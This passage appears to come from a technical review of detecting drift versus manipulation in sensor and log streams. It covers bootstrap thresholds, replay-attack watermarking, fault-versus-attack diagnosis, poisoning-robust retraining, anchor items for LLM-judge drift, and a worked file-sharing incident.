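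For the shuffled columns, Kulinski and colleagues put the records of each dataset in random order, which removes the dependence over time but keeps the relations between sensors. Time-Boot then detected most attacks. The relations between sensors were therefore strong enough to reveal the attacks, and changes over time had made them harder to detect in the original order. Most of the false alarm rates are still far above 5%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

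The COVID-19 results are the weakest evidence because Kulinski and colleagues interpolated daily counts to half-hour steps. This turned about 200 days of data into roughly 10,000 values, most of which add no new information.

### What a model of the dynamics can recover

Suppose two sensors with φ = 0.9 have a correlation of 0.43, and an operator compares their correlation in two windows of 500 readings. Because of the serial dependence, the correlation measured in one window has a standard deviation of 0.11, about three times the value for serially independent readings. The 5% threshold for the difference between the windows is therefore 0.31 instead of 0.10. If an intruder replaces one sensor's readings with an old recording, the true correlation drops to zero. The test detects this change 74% of the time, compared with almost every time if the readings were serially independent.

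Modeling the dynamics can recover the loss in this example. The residuals of the two AR(1) models also have a correlation of 0.43, but they are independent over time, so a test of the residuals detects the recording almost every time.

The real datasets are harder. Taking differences, as Kulinski and colleagues did, removes nearly all the autocorrelation of an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9. If their data behave similarly, much of the remaining variation comes from relations between sensors that change with the time of day, the season or people's habits. An autoregressive model with fixed coefficients can't capture these changes, so the operator would have to let the relations depend on the hour or the operating mode. Kulinski and colleagues suggest time-dependent density models but leave them for later work.

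Testing such models would also require a more realistic attack than shuffling, such as replaying a recording. Shuffling destroys a sensor's own autocorrelation, which a model of the dynamics would detect immediately, but a replay preserves it.

### Weekends, leaks and seasons

An operator who knows the main cycles in the data can remove some benign drift through the choice of window. In *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024) simulated a year of readings from 29 pressure sensors in a water network modelled on part of Limassol, Cyprus. Each sensor reported every 15 minutes, and each leak scenario had one leak, which persisted once it began. They slid two adjacent windows along the data and measured the MMD between them.

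With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, because people use water differently then. With one-week windows, it mainly flagged the leak. With two-week windows, seasonal change outweighed the leak.

The weekly cycle affects two adjacent seven-day windows equally, because each contains every hour of the week exactly once, wherever it starts. Even 6½ days is a poor choice, because the uncancelled part of the cycle makes the curve oscillate. A slow seasonal trend doesn't cancel, though. The centres of adjacent windows are one window length apart, so doubling the length doubles the difference the trend produces, while the leak's effect on the pressure stays the same. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that common fixed window schemes have blind spots, meaning changes they can't detect however much data they receive.

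With weekly windows, the best detectors were classifiers trained to tell the two windows apart. They reliably recognised even a 7 mm leak if it started exactly at the boundary between the windows. A linear version recognised it with a delay of about five days. These results measure how well the scores separate leaks from normal operation across thresholds, so they don't include a false alarm rate for any particular threshold.

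To set a threshold, the operator can compare adjacent clean weeks or resample whole weeks, since shorter blocks would break up the weekly cycle. But a year contains only 51 pairs of adjacent weeks, too few to estimate a small false alarm rate. Using a standard formula instead would ignore serial dependence. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) uses a KS test to look for leaks and sets the "effective" sample size for two windows of W records at W/2, the usual value for independent records.

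### Predicting a sensor from physics or from its neighbours

Water engineers usually look for leaks with a hydraulic model, which calculates the pressure each sensor should measure. A large residual, the difference between the measured and calculated pressure, suggests a leak. The model needs the diameter and roughness of the pipes and the current demand for water, and many companies don't know these. According to Vaquet and colleagues, such models find large leaks but usually miss smaller ones.

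A less demanding substitute is to predict each sensor's reading from the others. Vaquet and colleagues trained several such models on two leak-free weeks. The prediction errors separated leaks of about 15 to 19 mm from normal operation reasonably well, but did little better than chance for small leaks. The models stayed accurate after a small leak began, probably because the leak lowers neighbouring pressures together and so barely changes the relation between them. Forecasting the next reading from earlier ones worked even worse.

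Comparing each sensor with its neighbours can help the operator find the cause of an alarm. If a comparison of whole weeks raises an alarm but each sensor still agrees with its neighbours, a single manipulated sensor probably isn't the cause, and a leak or a change in demand is more plausible. If one sensor stops agreeing with the rest, the operator should suspect that sensor, but can't tell from the disagreement alone whether it is broken or somebody has tampered with it.

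A leak should affect nearby sensors most and distant ones less, whereas if a single sensor were faulty or manipulated, only its readings would change. Vaquet and colleagues guessed a leak's location by choosing the sensor with the smallest KS p-value. For 19 mm leaks, an average of 0.4 other sensors were closer to the leak than the chosen one, compared with 3.3 for 7 mm leaks.

### Separate monitors for inputs and outputs

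If a robot's camera degrades, its images change, but the robot's actual movements need not. In a new environment, both change. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, therefore run one monitor on the inputs and another on the outputs. Both monitors use the recency predictor described earlier and raise an alarm at the same score of 100, so the chance that the pair ever raises a false alarm is at most 2%.

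In a flight simulator, an aircraft used a camera to follow a runway's centreline. When Hindy and colleagues added noise to the images, the right monitor raised an alarm after 15 episodes on average. When they moved the aircraft to a new airport, it took 22. Conformal martingales took 38 and 63 episodes, respectively. A score of 100 requires at least 13 correct guesses, so the 15-episode delay is close to the minimum. Neither method raised a false alarm in the 100 trials without a shift, but with that many trials the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

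The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises the alarm first, because the others often follow. With noisy images, the input monitor raised the alarm after 16 episodes on average and the output monitor after 26, since errors in the images eventually affect the estimated positions. A third monitor, which tracks brightness, reacted first to a brightness change in 89% of trials. In the other 11%, the input monitor reacted first, and the operator would have blamed the wrong cause.

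Knowing the cause made the repair much more effective. The camera noise raised the model's mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.89. Replacing the sensor brought it back to 0.18, while ordinary retraining reduced it only to 0.55. But the monitors can't distinguish manipulation from wear, because someone who deliberately adds noise to the images would trigger the same monitor as a worn camera.

*WATCH* (2025) uses a pair of conformal martingales in a similar way. One monitors the inputs, and the other adapts to changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the relation between inputs and labels changes. If only the first martingale grows, the method classifies the shift as benign. "Benign" here means that the model can adapt to the shift, whatever its cause, so a shift caused by manipulation could also be classified as benign.

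### Adding a secret signal

An operator can test whether a machine's readings are live by adding a small random signal to its control commands and checking whether the readings respond. Engineers call this watermarking, and it mainly guards against replay attacks, in which an intruder substitutes old readings for current ones.

Suppose the state of the machine follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B(uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ,

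where uₜ is the controller's command, eₜ the secret signal and wₜ noise. The detector receives a reported reading zₜ and computes the residual

rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − Azₜ − B(uₜ + eₜ).

If the readings are genuine, the residual equals the noise. Now suppose there is no secret signal and the intruder replays readings from τ steps earlier. If the controller bases each command only on the current reading, it responds to the old readings with the old commands. The residual is then the old noise, wₜ₋τ, which looks normal. With the secret signal, the recording contains the machine's response to eₜ₋τ, but the detector subtracts the response to eₜ:

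rₜ₊₁ = wₜ₋τ + B(eₜ₋τ − eₜ).

The residual now has a larger variance and is correlated with the secret signal. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) bases detection on this correlation and notes that a stronger signal is easier to detect but makes control less accurate. If the signal moves the machine as much as the noise does, a replay triples the variance of the residual. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per reading, a test of the residual's size then takes about ten readings on average to detect the replay. If the signal's variance is a tenth as large, the test takes about 96 readings.

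The signal distinguishes replay from many kinds of drift, because an ageing machine still responds to current commands. If a worn motor responds 80% as strongly as before, the residual is correlated with the signal, but only a fifth as strongly as if there were no response. A complete lack of response points to a replay or a disconnected actuator. The signal can't show whether age or an intruder has made a thermometer read two degrees too high, because the readings still respond normally in both cases.

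*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) shows that the operator can add such a signal without redesigning the controller or the detector, and can calculate how a replay would change the residuals. Most methods need an explicit model of the machine. For controllers that rely on cameras, *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) instead uses a neural network to reduce each image to a few numbers and checks how those numbers respond to the commands.

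In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) limit how much the signal degrades control by training a policy that keeps it weak in normal operation and strengthens it when an attack seems likely. They tested the method on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, with a nominal false alarm rate of 0.5% per reading. The simulated intruder replayed old measurements while reversing the commands, and the detector raised an alarm after one step in all 40 runs. In a test on a physical stepper motor, with the same nominal rate, the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings.

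That false alarm rate is high for continuous use. It produces a false alarm every 200 readings on average, or every fifth of a second at the motor's native rate of 1,000 readings a second. An operator would have to act on the estimated probability, which combines evidence from many readings, rather than on single alarms. The calculation also assumes independent residuals. If the model missed part of the motor's dynamics, its residuals would be dependent, and the threshold would have to allow for that.

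### Faults and attacks in industrial plants

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of the resilience of computer-controlled machines, defines a fault as any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, and treats attacks as intentionally induced faults. Under this definition, a fault detector will also find attacks, but it needs further evidence to tell attacks from other faults.

Many studies use data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small, fully working water purification plant in Singapore. *SRLR* (2025) describes recordings from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. About 12% of the test readings were recorded during attacks. Because the labelled anomalies are attacks, a good score on these data shows that a detector can tell attacks from normal operation, but not that it can tell them from ordinary faults.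 *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) uses the attacks as examples of faults and tries to locate the affected part of the plant.

The high share of attacked readings also inflates precision. A detector that finds 90% of attacked readings and flags 1% of normal ones would have a precision of 93% on SWaT, but 8% in a plant where one reading in a thousand is under attack. Precision can be low even on test data. In a comparison that *SRLR* reports for a system that regulates the frequency of a power grid, one standard detector found every attacked reading, but five out of six readings it flagged were normal.

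An operator can separate faults from attacks by measuring at more than one place. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, put one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant. An intruder who alters data travelling between the two creates a disagreement that a fault in the plant does not. Xue and colleagues prove that the two causes leave different patterns in the residuals and confirm this in simulations. In practice, the plant-side detector needs a connection to the operator that the intruder doesn't control.

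Computer network records can provide evidence that is missing from the sensor data. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) notes that some attacks appear only in the physical measurements and others only in the network traffic. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence for small energy systems. Its method compares an incident's events with patterns based on expert knowledge of how software events relate to physical effects. It then lists possible causes, but an analyst still has to do part of the work. The evaluation consists of five case studies, including one of a wrong classification, so it shows how the method works but can't establish how often it is right.

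## Log streams and the decision to retrain after an alarm

Most log lines record an event, such as a login or a timeout, rather than a measurement. Types of event have no natural order, so the KS statistic doesn't apply to them directly. Log lines also come in bursts, since one user's session may produce forty lines and one failing disk may produce thousands. The set of possible events can change too, because a software release may add new messages.

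### From lines to series

Log analysts usually reduce each line to a template by replacing its variable parts with a placeholder. "Failed password for anna from 10.0.0.7" becomes "Failed password for * from *". *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) describes detectors that take sequences of such templates as input.

An operator can build two kinds of series from the templates. The first counts how often each template occurs per minute or per hour, which makes each interval a record with one feature per template. The MMD and the resampling of whole records then work as they do for sensors. The second gives each session a score, such as a model's estimate of how unusual its sequence of templates is, and a KS test can compare the scores. Counts rise during bursts of log messages, and session scores can reveal an unusual sequence even if every count is normal.

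Templates discard some useful information. *NLLog* (2026) presents a method that rewrites log lines in plain language before looking for anomalies, and lists the loss of rare addresses and identifiers among its limitations. An intruder who logs in normally from an unfamiliar address may leave every template count unchanged. The paper suggests tracking how often each value occurs as well.

### Resampling whole sessions or whole days

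Suppose a log contains eight sessions of ten lines each, and the operator monitors the share of lines that record a denied request. Seven sessions have no denials. The eighth comes from a script with an expired password, and eight of its ten lines record denials, so the share for the whole log is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

If the bootstrap draws 80 single lines, almost every resample contains denied requests (the probability of drawing none is 0.9⁸⁰, or 0.02%), and the share of denied requests has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. If it draws eight whole sessions with replacement, the probability of leaving out the script's session is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. A draw such as sessions 2, 8, 5, 8, 1, 7, 3 and 4 includes session 8, the script's session, twice, which doubles the share to 20%. Drawing sessions raises the standard deviation to 9.4 points and makes the variance 7.8 times as large.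 In a long window of such sessions, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on independent lines would raise false alarms about 48% of the time.

Drawing single sessions is enough only if the sessions are independent. An outage, for example, can make them dependent because it affects many at once. When sessions are dependent, the operator can sort them by time and draw blocks of consecutive sessions, choosing the block length as for sensors.

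If activity follows a daily cycle, it is safer to resample whole days, drawing working days and weekends separately. But a record contains few whole days, just as a sensor record contains few whole weeks. With 60 reference days, the operator can't reliably bring the false alarm rate below about 1 in 61, or one false alarm every two months.

Some sessions cross the boundary between two windows. If the operator cuts them at midnight, the pieces may look abnormal, for example because a login has no matching logout. Assigning each session to the day it ends avoids this, but an intruder could then delay detection by keeping a session open. The delay is limited if the detector scores any session that reaches a maximum length, even if it is still open.

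### New messages after a release

Suppose the operator monitors the share of lines whose template doesn't occur in the reference data. This share is zero in the reference data by definition, so every resample also gives zero, and the first new template raises an alarm. To get a realistic threshold, the operator can collect the templates from the first 30 days of the record and count the new ones on each of the next 30. These counts also show how many new messages an ordinary release brings.

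New templates can be common. *FAME* (2026) presents a method that sends each log line to a detector specialised for one type of failure. In a test on logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, 79.8% of the anomalous lines had templates that were absent from the setup data. The method still detected 97.7% of these 36,936 lines, because it places an unknown message near known messages that describe similar failures.

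The result is weak evidence of how often new messages would cause false alarms. Most of the unknown templates went to detectors whose category contains only anomalies, and any line sent to those detectors counted as anomalous. A harmless new message with similar wording might therefore have raised an alarm too.

An older detector, LogAnomaly, also uses the meaning of messages. According to *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems*, this helps it avoid false alarms from templates that first appear between two retrainings. But an attacker can sometimes insert text into a log, for instance through a user name. *NLLog* marks unseen templates as unknown, including any injected by an attacker, and recommends checking them against other sources.

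### Years of drift in security data

*AnoShift* (2022) is a benchmark for slower changes, built from network traffic from Kyoto University's honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Detectors train on data from 2006 to 2010 and are tested on a "near" period from 2011 to 2013 and a "far" period from 2014 to 2015. According to the benchmark's documentation, the performance of several detectors declines over time. A random split would have hidden much of this decline by putting records from every year in both the training and test data.

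One response is to choose features that change little. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by how far it moves from one period to the next and how far it has moved since the beginning. The second measure detects slow, steady drift that could look like stability from one period to the next. The candidate features include measures of which machines communicate with each other, since a network scan has to create unusual connections whatever tool the attacker uses.

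They tested the features on UGR16, a set of network traffic records. At the end of one test scenario, their measure of how well detection holds up was 0.60 with the selected features, 0.52 with features based on groups of connected machines, and 0.38 with ordinary traffic features. Stable features can therefore make retraining less urgent, but the operator can't use them to determine whether new data are safe to learn from.

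Michel and colleagues call drift in attack detection permanent and partly adversarial, because attackers change their methods and normal behaviour also changes. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Sheela and Dey, 2026) lists several harmless causes of drift in network measurements, including lasting changes in load, new scheduling and protocol changes.

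### Drift that depends on the classifier

An attacker trying to get past a classifier changes his behaviour in ways that the classifier accepts. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) conclude in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier. With a different classifier, the same attacker would have produced different data, whereas a hot summer raises thermometer readings regardless of which model monitors them.

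They illustrate this with two features that can each be 0 or 1. Legitimate records are (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker who can submit test records learns to send (1, 1), and his records become indistinguishable from legitimate ones. If it uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker can't learn by testing that the second feature is also 1 in legitimate records. If he sends (1, 0), the defender can detect the attack from the unused feature.

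Their Predict-Detect method therefore divides the informative features between two classifiers. One makes the public predictions. The other stays hidden, so an attacker can't learn its behaviour by submitting records. The detector tracks how often the two disagree:

Pₜ = λPₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ,

where dₜ is 1 if they disagree on record t and 0 otherwise, and λ is close to 1. It raises an alarm when Pₜ is more than three standard deviations from its usual value in the training data. The operator then labels a batch of new records, and both classifiers retrain only if accuracy has dropped significantly.

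Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers who first explored the public classifier and then sent only records they were confident it would accept. Each stream had 20,000 records, and the main attack began halfway through. The table gives the percentage accuracy over the whole stream. The margin detector counts records the classifier is uncertain about. The version of Predict-Detect in the table always keeps the same features hidden.

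| Stream | No retraining | Margin detector | Predict-Detect | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.1 | 93.8 |
| Mouse movements of humans and bots | 74.3 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Synthetic data | 74.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 95.7 |

The margin detector missed all four attacks because the attackers avoided the region where the classifier was uncertain. Predict-Detect detected all four using labels for at most 5% of the records. In longer streams with five successive attacks, it raised between five and seven alarms.

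The operator can also use the disagreements to choose which records to label first. In a test on a synthetic stream where 5% of records were malicious, the operator could label 5% of the batch. When the operator chose records at random, 4% were malicious. When up to half of the labels went to records on which the classifiers disagreed, 48% were malicious, and the retrained classifier's F₁ score was 0.84 instead of 0.66.

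These experiments don't show that disagreement separates attacks from benign drift. Legitimate records came from the same pool throughout, so only the attacker's records could change. A software release that altered half of the features could also make the classifiers disagree, and a drop in accuracy would then falsely confirm an attack. The simulation also drew records at random, without the bursts found in real logs. For real logs, the operator should set the limit for Pₜ by resampling sessions or days.

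### Retraining on manipulated data

Whether retraining helps depends largely on the labels. If analysts correctly label an intruder's sessions as malicious, retraining lets the classifier recognise them, which is how Predict-Detect recovers. But many anomaly detectors have no labels and treat all their training data as normal, including any sessions from an intruder. Without retraining, however, the old model keeps making avoidable errors after a benign change.

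In the simplest case the operator can compare expected costs. Let p be the probability that the new data contain manipulation, Cₘ the cost of a model that has learned it, and Cₛ the cost of keeping a stale model after benign drift. Retraining is cheaper on average if

p × Cₘ < (1 − p) × Cₛ, which means p < Cₛ/(Cₛ + Cₘ).

If learning the manipulation does 20 times as much harm as keeping a stale model, the limit on the probability of manipulation is 1/21, or 4.8%. In the earlier example, 2% of alarms came from manipulation, and a sudden start raised the probability to 6%. The operator would therefore retrain after an average alarm but investigate further after one with a sudden start. Keeping the old model ready to restore quickly lowers Cₘ and makes retraining less risky.

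Automatic updates to the reference period can make a detector treat a manipulation as normal without raising an alarm. Suppose an account downloads an average of 200 files a day, with a standard deviation of 40, and the detector compares each day with the previous 30. An intruder increases the daily number of downloads by one each day, so the expected number doubles after 200 days. Each day is on average 15.5 downloads above the mean of its reference period, which raises the alarm rate from 5% to about 7%, assuming independent days. A test against the original 30 days would almost certainly raise an alarm by then. The operator can run both comparisons, much as Michel and colleagues measure both recent and accumulated change.

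The original reference data may be contaminated as well. Suppose an attack produced the six highest values in 60 reference days, and the 5% threshold is the value exceeded on three of the 60 days. The threshold then lies in the middle of the attack values, so a repeat of the attack would go unnoticed about half the time. Testing on held-out days doesn't reveal the problem if they contain the attack too.

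The operator can partly fix this by computing a threshold from each of several separate stretches of the record and using the median. This works if most of the stretches are clean. Any stretch with a much higher threshold than the others is worth inspecting, since it may contain an attack or just an unusual week.

### Filtering out poisoned drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, look for a detector that follows valid drift but ignores poisoned data. They assume that valid drift becomes increasingly common as the stream goes on, whereas attacks are periodic and make up a small share of the records.

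Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, the kind of network that Bayram and Cordy use for accounts. It trains on small batches of labelled records and learns to reconstruct them. It tracks the trend in the reconstruction error and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next. To limit the influence of poisoned records, it gives less weight to records with unusually large errors and switches off inputs that look like noise.

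The rule for reporting drift is questionable because it treats a failure to find a relation between the series as evidence of drift. A standard test of whether one series helps to predict another has the null hypothesis that it doesn't. The test may fail to find a relation just because the trends are noisy, so its significance level doesn't control the false alarm rate.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 streams of one to ten million records. They either gave 5 to 25% of the records a wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 artificial clusters of 250 records each. Even 100 clusters make up 2.5% of a stream of a million records. The table gives the detector's robustness scores for two security datasets, next to those of the best of five standard detectors.

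| Dataset | Poison | Best standard detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | Wrong labels | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Network intrusions | Inserted clusters | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Botnet attacks on connected devices | Wrong labels | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Botnet attacks on connected devices | Inserted clusters | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The robust detector had the best score on all 12 streams for both kinds of poison, but it is unclear what the scores mean. The paper defines them as the relative loss of performance, so lower scores should be better, yet it ranks higher scores as better. Its formula for the average also divides by the number of poisoning levels twice, which would keep every score below 0.2. The scores probably show the share of performance that remains, in which case the ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

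The scores also measure the classifier's performance, not how often the detector reacted to poison or missed a valid change. A patient attacker can exploit the method's assumption by continuing to send records and gradually making them more common, so that they look like valid drift. Conversely, a harmless one-day event could look like an attack.

### Typing drift before acting

Some changes in the inputs don't require retraining. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) distinguishes three cases. In "real" drift, the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and the operator should retrain. In "virtual" drift, only the inputs have changed, and the operator can keep the model or recalibrate it. If the old and new inputs barely overlap, they are "incomparable", and the operator has to collect more data.

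The method trains two classifiers to guess whether a record comes from the reference data or the recent window. One sees only the inputs X, while the other also sees the label Y. With equally large samples, pure guessing gives an average logarithmic loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If the losses are H(X) and H(X, Y), the two measures are

- change in the inputs: I = ln 2 − H(X)
- change in the relation: D = H(X) − H(X, Y).

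Suppose the first classifier has a loss of 0.60 and the second 0.45. Then I = 0.09 and D = 0.15, which suggests the relation has changed. If only the inputs had changed, the label would add no information and the true D would be zero. The sum of I and D cannot exceed ln 2, so when I is close to that limit, D must be small whether or not the relation has changed. Oda calls the samples incomparable if I exceeds 90% of ln 2.

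In simulated streams, the method raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. It detected every change and identified its type correctly, after 500 to 1,650 records. On a stream with virtual drift, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. On a stream with real drift, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. When labels arrived 2,000 records late, the method needed 3,300 records instead of 1,300 to detect real drift, but it detected virtual drift as fast as before.

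Oda warns against giving the classifiers any log field that only increases with time, such as a line number or a timestamp, because it separates any two windows perfectly even if nothing else has changed.

Like *WATCH*, the method has no category for manipulation. If an intruder corrupts the labels, the method may report real drift and recommend retraining, which would train the model on the false labels. The operator has to check where the labels come from before acting on the reported drift type.

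### Trusted anchor items

An alarm may also come from a change in the monitoring system itself, such as a new version of the log parser. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for products based on language models. A second language model, the judge, scores the product's answers. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

Li sets aside up to 200 anchor items, which are old answers with fixed human scores. After every fifth new answer, the judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. A betting process like the conformal martingales described earlier monitors this gap.

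Items are drawn from the anchor set at random, so each draw is independent of the others, however strongly the new answers depend on each other. The anchor monitor therefore works on dependent streams without a block bootstrap.

When both the anchors and the main monitor raise an alarm, the method attributes the alarms to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of answers after the main one. After a real change to a stricter scoring instruction, the method gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. The product had also become worse in half of these runs, but the method attributed the alarms only to the judge, so an operator who repairs the judge should test the product again.

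With too few anchors, the method can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 answers, it did so for 48 of 60 simulated judge changes on the first dataset. The main monitor had responded to the judge's lower scores long before the anchors did.

Li also ran a common alternative on the anchors, a rolling-window z-test repeated at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other, compared with 3% for the betting process. The anchor draws are independent, so the high rates come from repeated testing, not serial dependence.

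For logs, the anchors can be a few hundred stored sessions that the operator regularly sends through the parser and the model. If their scores change, something in the processing has changed. If their scores stay the same while those of live sessions change, the cause is in the incoming logs or in how the machines produce and send them. Anchors can't show whether that cause is manipulation. They should look like ordinary sessions, so that an intruder who has compromised the parser can't pick them out and tamper only with the other sessions.

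### A procedure after an alarm

The following steps apply to sensors and logs alike.

1. Freeze the reference data, the threshold and the model. Suspend automatic updates and copy the raw records to a place that an intruder can't reach.
2. Confirm the change on fresh data. The new window must not overlap the first, and the gap between them should be longer than the dependence lasts. Two independent tests at the 5% level both raise false alarms only 0.25% of the time. A quiet second window doesn't rule out an attack that has paused. If errors could injure someone, switch to a safe mode before confirming anything.
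3. Locate the change. Compute the statistic for each sensor or template, then for each site, software version and group of accounts.
4. Look for a recorded cause, such as a release, maintenance, a holiday or unusual weather. It should explain where the change happened and how large it is, as well as when. If a team releases software every week, 29% of alarms at random times fall within two days after a release.
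5. Compare with a trusted channel. This can be a hand-held thermometer, a set of anchors, or a log on a separate server that the monitored machines can't alter.
6. Decide what to do with the model and the new data.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The anchors have changed | Repair the parser or model, then test the stream again |
| A benign cause explains the change, and the model still predicts well | Keep the model and build a new reference |
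| A benign cause explains the change, but the model has become inaccurate | Retrain on records that the trusted channel supports |
| The trusted channel contradicts the records | Exclude them, and recover the sensors or accounts |
| The cause remains unclear | Keep the frozen model, label more records and limit automatic actions |

An operator who retrains should run the new model alongside the old one before switching to it. The operator can test both on older clean data, known attacks and verified new records. If the new model accepts the new records but misses a known attack that the old model detected, its training data may have been manipulated.

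### A failed-renewal alarm

Suppose a company uses a model to find stolen accounts in the logs of its file-sharing service, which handles 2,000 sessions each working day. A detector monitors the share of sessions in which the app fails to renew the user's login. Over 60 reference days, the share averaged 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between days. Resampling whole days gives a threshold of about 2.8% for detecting an increase at the 5% significance level. The formula for independent sessions gives 2.5%, but about 15% of ordinary days would exceed that threshold.

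On Tuesday the renewal fails in 72 sessions, or 3.6%, and the detector raises an alarm. The operator suspends the model's nightly update and copies the logs. On Wednesday the number is 74, so the change persists.

He then separates Tuesday's sessions by app version. The 1,500 sessions on older versions contain 30 failures, the usual 2.0%. The 500 sessions on version 5.0 contain 42, or 8.4%. The company released version 5.0 on Monday evening, with new code for renewing logins. The release accounts for when the failure rate rose and in which sessions, and an operator in a hurry would retrain at this point.

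The stored anchor sessions get the same scores as before, so the parser and the model have not changed. The operator next checks the authentication server's log, which the file-sharing service can't alter. In 30 of the 42 cases, the server rejected the renewal and the user logged in again from a familiar device. In the other 12, the session continued without a new login. All 12 belong to accounts that nobody had used for months and contain large downloads. Version 5.0 apparently has a flaw that lets an intruder keep stolen sessions alive.

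The company locks the 12 accounts and withdraws version 5.0. The operator labels the 12 sessions as attacks and excludes them from the data that define normal behaviour. If he had retrained on all of Tuesday's sessions as normal, the intruder would have supplied 12 of the 42 examples of a failed renewal in version 5.0, or 29%. The corrected release stops both kinds of failure, so he could not have inferred from the return to 2.0% that there had been an intruder.
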